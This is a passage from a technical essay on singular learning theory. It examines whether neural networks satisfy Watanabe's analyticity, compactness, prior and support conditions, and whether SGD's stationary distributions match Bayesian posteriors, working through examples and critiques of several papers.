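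They also estimated LLCs for trained agents with the cheese always in the corner. The last two phases then both have zero regret. The transition between them was still often visible as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope, though the estimates varied much more within and between runs.

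## Do neural networks meet the smoothness and boundedness conditions?

Besides their conditions on the data, the theorems require the log density ratio to be analytic in the weights, the parameter set to be compact, and the prior to be positive at the optimum. Every setting of the weights must also give a distribution with the same support as $q$, meaning that it allows the same outcomes. Networks can violate each of these conditions. Most of the violations do little harm, but a classifier for cleanly labeled data may have no optimal weights, which leaves $\lambda$ undefined.

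### Kinks in the loss

Resolution of singularities needs an analytic function, and many network components are analytic. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) lists affine maps, softmax, tanh and the activation functions SiLU and exact GELU. GELU multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size, is analytic if it adds a positive constant to the variance before dividing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that attention is analytic jointly in its weights and inputs. So for any given input, a transformer built from these parts is analytic in its weights, while a network with ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, is not.

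The smoothness condition requires the power series to converge over a common range of weights for all inputs, which an analytic activation function does not guarantee. The series for $\tanh(bx)$ in powers of $b$ converges only for $|b| < \pi/(2|x|)$. With Gaussian inputs, $|x|$ has no upper bound, and the series for $\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)]$ diverges for every nonzero $b$. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* avoids this problem by assuming bounded inputs.

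This failure does not affect the volume exponent. Near $b = 0$ the average lies between two positive multiples of $b^2$, so it has the same exponent as $b^2$. Wei and Lau note more generally that a non-analytic model may have an equivalent analytic representation, as Watanabe showed for mixtures of Gaussians.

In a ReLU network, the loss on one example has a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Averaging over inputs smooths these kinks, because different inputs put them at different weights. Suppose that a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - b)$ learns the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with Gaussian noise of variance one, and that $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The excess loss is then

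$$K(b) = \tfrac14\left(b^2 - \tfrac23 b^3\right) \text{ for } 0 \le b \le 1, \qquad K(b) = \tfrac14\left(b^2 - \tfrac13 b^3\right) \text{ for } -1 \le b < 0.$$

The two formulas agree at $b = 0$ up to the second derivative, but the third derivative jumps, so $K$ is not analytic there. The jump remains because the target has its own kink at that point. The jump doesn't affect the exponent, which is $1/2$, as it is for any loss close to $b^2$. The empirical loss averages over finitely many examples, so it keeps all its kinks.

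### Volume exponents without analyticity

A volume law still holds for many ReLU networks. This follows from results about subanalytic functions, a class that includes piecewise polynomials. *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions* (2022) states a theorem of Comte, Lion and Rolin that integrating a globally subanalytic function over some of its variables gives a finite sum of products of subanalytic functions and their logarithms. *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions* (2009) shows that further integration stays within this class, and *On subanalytic geometry* (2025) also covers the result.

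Suppose a ReLU teacher generates the targets with Gaussian noise, and the inputs are uniform on a box. The network is linear in $x$ on each polytope of inputs where the same units are active. Integrating the squared error over such a polytope gives a rational function of the weights, so $K$ is piecewise rational. For a uniform prior on a box, $V(\varepsilon)$ is then the integral of a subanalytic function. A subanalytic function of one variable has an expansion in fractional powers near zero, so $V(\varepsilon)$ again behaves like $c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$ times an integer power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with $\lambda$ rational.

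Unlike in the analytic case, $\lambda$ can be zero. An analytic function that vanishes on a set of positive volume must vanish everywhere on a connected domain, but a ReLU network can be exactly optimal throughout a region. Take the network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ with inputs $x \ge 0$, $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$, unit noise and a true output of zero. Let $a$ and $b$ range from −1 to 1. If $b \le 0$, the unit is off for every input and $K = 0$. If $b > 0$, then $K = a^2b^2/2$. The near-optimal area is

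$$V(\varepsilon) = 2 + 2\sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

As $\varepsilon \to 0$, the area tends to 2, half the area of the square, so $\lambda = 0$ and $m = 1$. With a uniform prior, the free energy tends to $nL_n(w_0) + \log 2$, with no $\log n$ term. If the inputs take both signs, a unit with negative $b$ is active on the negative inputs, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, as for a linear unit. Hidden units after the first ReLU layer receive only nonnegative inputs, so negative weights and biases can always switch them off.

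Replacing ReLU with GELU makes the model analytic but doesn't change much in practice. A GELU unit that receives −5 outputs about $-1.4 \times 10^{-6}$. Changing its outgoing weight from 0 to 1 raises the squared-error loss by about $10^{-12}$, which is too little to detect with any realistic dataset. The exact $\lambda$ of a GELU network depends on such differences, so the ReLU network's $\lambda$ can describe the model better at realistic sample sizes.

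### From volume to free energy for ReLU networks

A volume exponent alone does not determine the free energy, because the analytic proof also divides the log density ratio by $u^k$ to control sampling noise. An upper bound needs less. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a smaller ReLU network generates the data and start from an inequality that holds without analyticity:

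$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \le nS - \log\int \exp(-nK(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

They then restrict the integral to a set where $K$ is at most a constant over $n$. In this set, the weights that copy the teacher lie within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of their correct values. Surplus units have negative incoming weights that switch them off, so their outgoing weights are free. Surplus layers have positive weights close to the identity, so their ReLUs act linearly and the last layer can undo their effect. Only the copied weights must get closer to their correct values as $n$ grows, and each adds $\frac12 \log n$ to the bound.

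For bounded or nonnegative inputs, Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore bound the coefficient of $\log n$ by half the teacher's parameter count. A teacher with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, so the bound is 30.5. The bound is still 30.5 if the student has three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, or about two million parameters. For general inputs it rises to 528 because it also counts the outgoing weights of the 995 surplus units in the first hidden layer.

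The argument gives no matching lower bound. It also requires the smallest divergence from $q$ that the model can achieve to be smaller than order $1/n$. A fixed network that cannot reproduce $q$ fails this condition once $n$ is large.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) derives a formula for $\lambda$ itself in networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The method divides the input space into regions where the same units are active. The network is linear within each region, and $\lambda$ is a sum of learning coefficients of linear networks, one for each group of units. Units that are off for all inputs near the optimum add nothing to the sum. The paper also shows that, for a softmax output with squared error on the probabilities, the exponent depends only on differences between the logits (the inputs to the softmax).

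This reduction needs the activation pattern to stay essentially fixed near the optimum. That condition fails at the origin of the example $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$, where the sign of $b$ switches the unit on or off for every input. The linear formula would give $1/2$ there instead of the correct value, 0.

Although ReLU networks of the kind above are not analytic, they still have volume exponents, and their free energy has an upper bound in the realizable case. The full theorem still has no general proof for them.

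### When the best weights are at infinity

Compactness matters more for classifiers. Suppose that the input is 1 or −1 and the label always equals its sign. Logistic regression with one weight gives the correct label probability $1/(1 + e^{-w})$, so the population loss is

$$L(w) = \log(1 + e^{-w}).$$

The loss approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. The optimal set is therefore empty, so there is no $w_0$ from which to measure excess loss, and $\lambda$ is undefined. The same happens with any classifier that separates the classes perfectly and can scale up its logits.

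We could instead measure the excess loss from the limiting value of zero. The loss is below a small $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is greater than about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the prior mass of that region depends entirely on the prior's tail.

| Prior on $w$ | Prior mass with loss below $\varepsilon$ | Leading growth of the free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | roughly $\exp\left(-\frac12(\log 1/\varepsilon)^2\right)$ | $\frac12(\log n)^2$ |
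| Density $\frac{s}{2}e^{-s\lvert w\rvert}$ | $\frac12\varepsilon^s$ | $s\log n$ |
| Cauchy | about $1/(\pi\log(1/\varepsilon))$ | $\log\log n$ |

Only the exponential tail gives a positive, finite exponent, which equals the prior's decay rate $s$. With the Gaussian prior and a million examples, the free energy is about 77, compared with a penalty of 6.9 for a regular model with one parameter.

Wei and Lau suggest adding points at infinity to make the parameter space compact, and note that the log density ratio must then be analytic at those points too. In the example, the coordinate $v = 1/w$ turns the loss into roughly $e^{-1/v}$. All its derivatives vanish as $v$ falls to zero, so no convergent power series describes it there. With $v = e^{-w}$, the loss becomes $\log(1 + v)$, which is analytic at $v = 0$, and a uniform density in $v$ gives $\lambda = 1$. But assuming a uniform density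 in $v$ means choosing an exponential prior on $w$.

Label noise gives the population loss a minimum at a finite weight again. If 1 percent of labels are wrong, the best weight is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, the second derivative there is 0.0099, and $\lambda = 1/2$. The training loss can still lack a minimum. A sample of 100 examples contains no wrong labels with probability 0.37, and then the training loss keeps falling as $w$ grows. The training loss also lacks a minimum for a large network that can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, even when the population loss has one.

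Restricting $w$ to $|w| \le B$ also restores an optimum, at the boundary $w = B$. As in the earlier Gaussian boundary example, $\lambda = 1$. But the slope of the loss there is only $1/(1 + e^B)$, which has little effect on the posterior until $n$ is around $e^B$, or 22,000 for $B = 10$. Wei and Lau remark that computers make the parameter space compact in practice. This formally satisfies the condition, but 32-bit floating-point numbers extend to about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and with $B$ that large, no dataset could reach $n \approx e^B$.

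Weight decay adds a penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss. With $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, the penalized loss in the example has its minimum at $w \approx 7.2$, with $\lambda = 1/2$. The penalty can also remove the degeneracy that the theory is meant to measure. In the earlier network with output $w_1w_2x$, the optimal weights form a hyperbola. A small $\gamma$ replaces the hyperbola with two isolated optima, both with $w_1 = w_2$, and raises $\lambda$ from $1/2$ to 1.

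The loss has no minimum at finite weights for classifiers with clean labels, a serious failure that we can repair only by changing the problem. The failure is milder for language models, where lowering the probability of a continuation that never occurs always reduces the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) has the same difficulty, because the closed ball that Lau and colleagues use is compact but must be centered on a local minimum.

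### Initialization, weight decay and the prior

If the prior is smooth and positive at the optimum $w_0$, its exact shape doesn't affect $\lambda$. Aoyagi proves this by noting that such a prior lies between two positive constants near $w_0$, so it changes volumes only by bounded factors. The prior's shape does affect the bounded remainder of the free energy, which need not be small. In a regular model, doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior adds at most $d\log 2$ to the free energy, which is about a tenth of $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ for a million examples.

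A network's random initialization acts differently from a prior, although researchers sometimes treat it as one. Initialization determines where training starts, while a prior reweights the final parameters. For example, a network with output $w^2x$ and true slope 1 has optima at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. If $w$ starts from a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, gradient descent with small steps reaches $w = 1$ in 97.7 percent of runs. If the same Gaussian is the prior, the posterior density at $w = 1$ is about $e^{80}$ times the density at $w = -1$.

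Some initialization distributions would not be valid priors for the trained weights, because they can give those weights zero density. By default, PyTorch draws each weight of a linear layer with 1,024 inputs uniformly between −1/32 and 1/32. If training moves a weight to 0.1, it lies outside that range.

Weight decay corresponds more closely to a prior. Over $n$ examples the total penalty is $\frac{n\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which at $\beta = 1$ is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density with variance $1/(n\gamma)$, up to a constant. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $\gamma = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, the standard deviation is 0.2. Watanabe's theorems assume a fixed prior, but this one narrows as $n$ grows if $\gamma$ stays the same. We can fix this by treating the penalty as part of the loss, which changes $\lambda$ as in the hyperbola example.

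A prior that vanishes on the optimal set can raise $\lambda$. If $K = w^2$ and the prior is proportional to $|w|^s$ near zero, then

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \int_{|w| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}} |w|^s\,dw \propto \varepsilon^{(s+1)/2},$$

so $\lambda = (s+1)/2$. In the resolved coordinates, the prior's zeros add to the exponents $h_j$. Aoyagi writes that a model cannot reach the optimal parameter if the prior is zero there. That is right if the prior vanishes on a whole neighborhood, but the posterior in this example still concentrates at $w = 0$, with a larger penalty.

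If the prior vanishes on only part of the optimal set, $\lambda$ may not change. For $K = w_1^2w_2^2$, a prior proportional to $w_1^2$ leaves $\lambda$ at $1/2$ and reduces $m$ from 2 to 1. A prior proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$ raises $\lambda$ to $3/2$. A Gaussian prior has no zeros, so this failure is easy to avoid with the usual priors.

### Common support

The support condition keeps the log density ratio finite. With finite logits, a softmax gives every label a positive probability, so the model's support is the same for all weights. If some labels never occur for a given input, $q$ has smaller support than the model and the condition fails as stated. This failure is harmless because outcomes that never occur contribute nothing to averages under $q$.

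The condition matters when the model's support changes with its parameters. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to $w$, fitted to data from the same model with $w = 1$, has infinite population loss for $w < 1$ and excess loss $\log w$ for $w \ge 1$. For small $\varepsilon$, the parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length close to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ instead of the regular value $1/2$. Networks with softmax outputs or Gaussian noise of fixed variance do not have this problem. A classifier that masks some labels according to its weights could have it, since its loss would be infinite whenever a masked label occurred.

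## What distribution does stochastic gradient descent settle into?

The Bayesian learner in Watanabe's theorems has a posterior distribution over weights, whereas a run of SGD returns a single set of weights. Repeating the run with new random seeds would give a distribution of endpoints, but that distribution need not be a Gibbs posterior at any temperature.

Even if stochastic gradient descent (SGD) sampled weights exactly from the posterior, a single draw would have a higher expected loss than the prediction averaged over the posterior. To study how the distribution SGD produces differs from the posterior, researchers usually look for a stationary distribution, which is a distribution over weights that the training dynamics leave unchanged.

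*Math for AI safety* notes that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. But where the weights end up depends on the noise in the gradients, so the shared derivation does not determine it.

### From updates to a diffusion

At each step, SGD averages the gradients of $B$ randomly chosen examples and moves the weights against that average, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$. The average has mean $\nabla L_n(w)$ and covariance $C(w)/B$, where $C(w)$ is the covariance of the gradient across single training examples. If $B$ is large enough for the central limit theorem, the update is approximately

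$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L_n(w_k) + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\,C(w_k)^{1/2} z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. Now let each step take a time $\eta$, so that a short interval $dt$ contains $dt/\eta$ steps. The gradient terms add up to $-\nabla L_n\,dt$. The variances of the noise terms add up to $(\eta^2/B)\,C \cdot dt/\eta = (\eta/B)\,C\,dt$. For small $\eta$ this gives the stochastic differential equation

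$$dw = -\nabla L_n(w)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/B}\;C(w)^{1/2}\,dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion. With $D(w) = \eta\,C(w)/(2B)$, the probability density $p(w, t)$ of the weights obeys the Fokker–Planck equation

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\left[p\,\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial w_i} + \sum_j \frac{\partial (D_{ij}\,p)}{\partial w_j}\right].$$

Suppose that the noise has the same variance $c$ in every direction and at every $w$. Then $D$ is the identity matrix times $T = \eta c/(2B)$, and the bracket vanishes when $p\,\nabla L_n + T\,\nabla p = 0$. The solution is

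$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L_n(w)}{T}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2B}{\eta c}\,L_n(w)\right).$$

This is a Gibbs posterior with a flat prior and $n\beta = 2B/(\eta c)$. For $c = 1$, $B = 128$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $n\beta$ is 2,560, so $\beta$ is about 0.05 with 50,000 examples. The temperature $T$ does not depend on $n$, so if the learning rate and batch size stay fixed, a larger dataset doesn't narrow the distribution, although it does narrow the true posterior. Keeping $\beta = 1$ would require a learning rate that shrinks like $1/n$.

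Langevin training satisfies the noise assumption because it adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses this fact to interpret the same equations both as Bayesian inference and as the result of training. It notes that the noise in plain SGD is not independent and identically distributed. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats plain SGD as a Gibbs sampler by assuming that the gradient covariance $C$ varies slowly with the weights. That assumption is not enough to justify the treatment, because even a constant $C$ can be much larger in some directions than in others.

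### Uneven noise around a quadratic minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, allow uneven noise but keep the rest of the problem simple. They assume that the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance $C$, that the steps are small, and that the loss near the minimum is quadratic with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives $H$. The stationary distribution is then Gaussian, and its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

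$$\Sigma H + H \Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

The posterior at $\beta = 1$ has covariance $H^{-1}/n$ instead. $C$ and $H$ estimate the matrices $I$ and $J$ from the discussion of misfit, which are equal when the model is correct, so with plenty of data $C$ and $H$ are nearly equal at the optimum. The equation then gives $\Sigma = \eta/(2B)$ times the identity, so SGD spreads equally in all directions, while the posterior spreads most where the curvature is smallest. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, the posterior is ten times wider in the flatter one.

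Taking the trace of the equation shows that the mean excess training loss is $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(C)/(4B)$ under SGD, compared with $d/(2n)$ under the posterior. The SGD value depends on the total variance of the gradients instead of the number of parameters, so loss fluctuations during ordinary training do not provide an estimate of $\lambda$.

Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD to sample from the posterior with little computation, so they looked for settings that bring it closest to the posterior. The best constant learning rate is $2Bd/(n\,\mathrm{tr}\,C)$. Multiplying each gradient by the matrix $(2B/n)\,C^{-1}$ instead of a learning rate makes the stationary distribution equal to the posterior, under their assumptions. For linear regression on wine-quality data, the covariances they predicted closely matched the ones they measured. *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*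 (2016) is an earlier version of the argument.

Neural networks violate the assumption that $H$ is positive definite. If $C = H$, the noise is also zero along a flat direction, so SGD does not move along it in the quadratic approximation. If $C$ is nonzero along a flat direction, which is how relatively finite variance fails at a minimum, the weights perform a random walk along it, and there is no stationary distribution unless higher-order terms in the loss or a boundary confine them.

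### Does probability circulate?

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured $C$ in small networks trained on the MNIST and CIFAR image datasets and found that its rank was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of weights. They write the stationary density as $e^{-\Phi/T}$, with the temperature $T$ set by $\eta/(2B)$, and show that the potential $\Phi$ equals the training loss only when the noise is isotropic. Otherwise, the most likely weights need not be minima of the loss.

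They also argue that SGD moves around closed loops. Consider a quadratic loss with curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$, and noise of equal strength in both coordinates with correlation $r$. The stationary probability current is then proportional to

$$r\,\frac{h_1 - h_2}{h_1 + h_2}.$$

The density stays constant, but individual runs tend to circle the minimum in one direction. In a quadratic basin, this circulation requires that $C$ and $H$ do not commute, meaning that no single set of axes makes both matrices diagonal. Chaudhari and Soatto's claim that any anisotropic noise causes circulation is too broad, because when $C = H$ the noise can be very uneven without causing any.

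Their theory assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating part of the drift has zero divergence. To test it, they trained a small fully connected network on 7-by-7-pixel MNIST images for 100,000 epochs, with a final learning rate of 0.001. The weights remained correlated over long stretches of training, their movements had low-frequency components, and the size of the full gradient fell by only a factor of about three. These findings rule out simple Brownian motion, but they don't show that the weights move in loops. In an ordinary quadratic basin, the weights' position along a direction with curvature $h$ stays correlated for about $1/(\eta h)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $h = 0.0001$, this is ten million steps, so flat directions alone could produce long correlations.

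Chaudhari and Soatto also present a two-dimensional example that ends in a cycle around a saddle point. They construct its drift by adding a rotation to a gradient. The resulting drift is not the gradient of any loss, so the example illustrates circulation but does not show that SGD produces such a cycle. They acknowledge that practitioners train deep networks for only a few epochs.

### Noise that depends on the weights

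The noise strength can also vary from point to point. Let $w$ be the distance from the optimum in one dimension, with loss $L = hw^2/2$ and diffusion coefficient $D(w) = c\,(w^2 + s^2)$. The probability current vanishes when $hwp + (Dp)' = 0$. Writing $u = Dp$, we get

$$\frac{u'}{u} = -\frac{hw}{c\,(w^2 + s^2)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \propto (w^2 + s^2)^{-h/(2c)},$$

and dividing by $D$ gives the stationary density

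$$p(w) \propto (w^2 + s^2)^{-1 - h/(2c)}.$$

The posterior for this loss is Gaussian, but the SGD distribution has power-law tails, so no choice of temperature makes the two match.

Linear regression with a single weight has this form. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is half the squared error, then $h = 1$, $c = \eta/B$ and $s^2 = \sigma^2/2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and one example per batch, the density is proportional to $(w^2 + s^2)^{-6}$. With 128 examples per batch, the exponent is −641, and the distribution is nearly Gaussian except far in the tails. So in this example the heavy tails matter only for small batches or large learning rates. The variance is $cs^2/(h - c)$, which is finite only if $c < h$.

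The constant $s$ measures the noise that remains at the optimum. If the model fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero there and $s = 0$. As $s$ approaches zero, the whole SGD distribution narrows in proportion to $s$ and concentrates at the minimum. The posterior keeps its width of $1/\sqrt{nh}$, because a finite dataset still leaves the weight uncertain. SGD can therefore stop moving once the network fits its training data perfectly, while a posterior sampler in the same basin continues to move.

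In *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), Meng, Gong and colleagues measured the total gradient variance around minima of a plain convolutional network and a ResNet18. In both networks, a quadratic curve centered near the minimum fitted the variance well. Their formula for the density omits the $-1$ in the exponent because they use a different convention for stochastic integrals. The convention used here matches SGD, which computes each gradient before taking the step. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) argues that heavy-tailed distributions arise generically for squared-error losses. *Power-law Dynamic arising from machine learning* (2023) proves that this kind of diffusion has a unique stationary distribution if the learning rate is small enough.

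Chaudhari and Soatto, by contrast, concluded that the noise hardly depends on the weights, since the eigenvalues of $C$ were nearly identical after 20, 40 and 100 percent of training. The two findings are compatible because Meng and colleagues moved the weights away from a converged minimum, while Chaudhari and Soatto compared points along a training run in which the gradient stayed large.

Training may not reach its stationary distribution, even if that distribution is unique. With constant isotropic noise, the time to cross a barrier of height $\Delta L$ grows like $e^{\Delta L/T}$. At the temperature of the earlier example, about 0.0004, a barrier of 0.01 gives a factor of about $10^{11}$, so a run of ordinary length may reach equilibrium only within one basin, if at all. Meng and colleagues show that the crossing time grows only as a power of the barrier height if the noise increases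 with the loss in the same way along the whole escape path.

### Where two lines of minima cross

Singular models also raise the question of where SGD ends up along a connected set of equally good weights. In the earlier network with one linear hidden unit and a true slope of zero, the excess loss is $L = x^2y^2/2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the weights and the inputs have unit variance. For simplicity, we use the population loss throughout, which ignores sampling noise.

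With a flat prior on the square from −1 to 1, integrating $e^{-nL}$ over $y$ gives about $\sqrt{2\pi/n}\,/\,|x|$, except very near $x = 0$. The posterior density along the axis therefore grows as $1/|x|$ toward the crossing. A stretch of axis away from the origin has mass of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while a neighborhood of the origin has mass of order $(\log n)/\sqrt{n}$. Doing the integral more precisely, the fraction of the posterior with both weights below $r$ in absolute value is

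$$\frac{\log n - 4\log(1/r) + 1.27}{\log n + 1.27}.$$

For a million examples and $r = 0.1$ this is 39 percent, although the central square covers only 1 percent of the area. The fraction tends to 1 as $n$ grows, but only logarithmically.

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends elsewhere. Its equations are $\dot{x} = -xy^2$ and $\dot{y} = -x^2y$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 - y^2) = -2x^2y^2 + 2x^2y^2 = 0.$$

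Since $x^2 - y^2$ never changes, a run that starts at $(0.8, 0.6)$ ends at $(0.53, 0)$. Only runs that start with $|x| = |y|$ end at the origin. If the starting points are uniform on the square, 3.5 percent of runs end within 0.1 of the origin.

Adding a little noise is not enough to make the two answers agree. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that the limits of zero noise and infinite time need not commute. Here, if we remove the noise first, the weights stay at $(0.53, 0)$ however long we train. If we instead run Langevin training forever at a fixed temperature and then lower the temperature, the distribution concentrates at the origin.

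### What minibatch noise does to a symmetry

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that the noise of SGD gives yet another answer. They consider losses with a rescaling symmetry, like those of this network and of ReLU networks. For two single weights, they prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,|x^2 - y^2| = -\frac{\eta}{B}\,C_0\,|x^2 - y^2|,$$

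where $C_0$ is the variance across examples of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $xy$. The random terms cancel, so the difference decays without fluctuating. In the example with unit label noise, $C_0$ is about 1 near the axes, and the difference shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $B/\eta^2$ steps. This is 12,800 steps for $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 128$, but 1.28 million for $\eta = 0.01$.

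Once $|x| = |y|$, the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, and in the continuous approximation the weights shrink to zero with probability one. SGD with noisy labels therefore converges to the crossing, where the posterior has only part of its mass. Without label noise, $C_0$ is zero on the axes, so balancing stops wherever the weights reach an axis.

Degeneracy does not explain this preference, as the case with a true slope of 1 shows. In that case, the optimal weights form the hyperbola $xy = 1$, and the LLC is $1/2$ at every point on it. The table compares the outcomes.

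| Training method | True slope 0 | True slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | A point on an axis, fixed by the start | A point on the hyperbola, fixed by the start |
| SGD with noisy labels and a small learning rate | The origin | Near $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ |
| Isotropic noise, flat prior on a bounded region | Both axes, densest at the origin | All of the hyperbola, evenly in $\log(x/y)$ |

Ziyin and colleagues confirmed the contrast in simulations with a nonzero slope. The difference $x^2 - y^2$ stayed constant under gradient descent, decayed to zero under SGD and diverged when they added isotropic noise. They also proved that active units in a two-layer ReLU network have the gradient noise needed for balancing if the target noise has full rank. In their experiment with such a network, the norms of the two layers became approximately equal.

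Exact stationary distributions are known for linear networks of any depth and width in which each hidden unit has its own chain of weights. These distributions occupy a low-dimensional subset of weight space, so they cannot be Gibbs posteriors with a smooth prior. For general nonlinear networks, the symmetry argument determines the balance between layers but not the full distribution.

### Langevin motion along the set of minima

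Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies isotropic noise without assuming that the minima are isolated or form a smooth surface. He writes the dynamics as

$$dX = -b\,\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_t,$$

where $V$ is a nonnegative analytic loss, $B_t$ is Brownian motion and $b$ is a large constant, the reciprocal of the learning rate. The process starts on the zero set of $V$ and stays close to it. Larsson divides this set into strata, each containing the points with a particular $\lambda$ and $m$, and derives a candidate for the motion on each stratum as $b$ goes to infinity.

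For $V = x^2y^2/2$, the fast fluctuations across the $x$-axis produce a drift of $-1/x$ along it, because the low-loss strip is wider near the origin. The process reaches the origin and stops there. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, a path that starts on the axis $w_1 = 0$, where $\lambda = 1/2$, reaches the other axis, where $\lambda = 1/4$, and then moves along it. In general, the candidate process passes from less singular strata to more singular ones and does not return. Of all these theories, Larsson's gives the learning coefficient the most direct role in the dynamics.

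Larsson notes that the result does not prove that the training process converges to the candidate, and that it requires isotropic noise and an analytic loss. The result also concerns the zero set of the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's coefficients come from the population loss, and the two sets can differ in shape. In the tiny network with a true slope of zero, the slope that best fits a million noisy examples typically has a magnitude of about 0.001. The minimizers of the training loss then form a smooth hyperbola that passes about 0.045 from the origin and has no crossing, so the limiting process has no point more singular than the others to settle at.

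### A porous-medium model of training

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, presented at the ICLR conference, connect plain SGD to the posterior through the LLC. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow channels slow a particle down. The distance from the start grows as $t^{1/2}$ in ordinary diffusion. In their model it grows as

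$$R(t) \sim t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how fast the process reaches new low-loss weights. Their theory predicts $d_s \le \lambda$, so late training should be no faster than ordinary diffusion. They then define an effective diffusion coefficient at a length scale $\xi$,

$$D_\xi = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}.$$

In a region where $\lambda$ and therefore $D_\xi$ are roughly constant, the stationary density is proportional to $\exp(-\eta L_n/D_\xi)$. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior, and the LLC affects only its temperature. The formula describes the distribution within one region, but it does not determine how probability divides between regions with different learning coefficients, which Watanabe's free energy is used to compare.

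The argument depends on replacing the diffusion matrix with a single number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take this matrix to be proportional to $H$, with nearly all of its eigenvalues close to zero. They prove that its distance from some multiple of the identity becomes arbitrarily small for small learning rates or large batches. But the matrix shrinks at the same rate, so the relative error does not improve. If 1 percent of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the closest multiple of the identity differs from the matrix by 99.5 percent of the matrix's size. In a quadratic basin, noise proportional to $H$ gives the spherical distribution derived earlier, which is not a tempered posterior unless all curvatures are equal.

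They first tested the growth law by continuing to train three small language models on the TinyStories dataset for 1,000 steps, and by fine-tuning image classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, ending with 2,000 steps of SGD.

| Model | LLC estimate | $d_s$ | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
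| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |

Power laws fitted these runs closely, with $r^2$ of at least 0.98. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker computed $d_s$ by multiplying the fitted exponent by $2\lambda$, so the data do not independently test the relation between the two dimensions. The bound $d_s \le \lambda$ then amounts only to the exponent being at most $1/2$. A quadratic basin with many different curvatures could also produce slow growth, because the weights stop spreading along steep directions before flat ones. The ResNets barely moved, since at an exponent of 0.004, a thousandfold increase in time adds 3 percent to the distance.

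The spectral dimension $d_s$ also varied widely between runs. In 50 runs of the same MNIST network from different initializations, LLC estimates ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, but $d_s$ ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. At $\xi = 0.5$, the values from two of these runs would give $D_\xi$ of about 330 and 2, which means very different temperatures for the same architecture and data.

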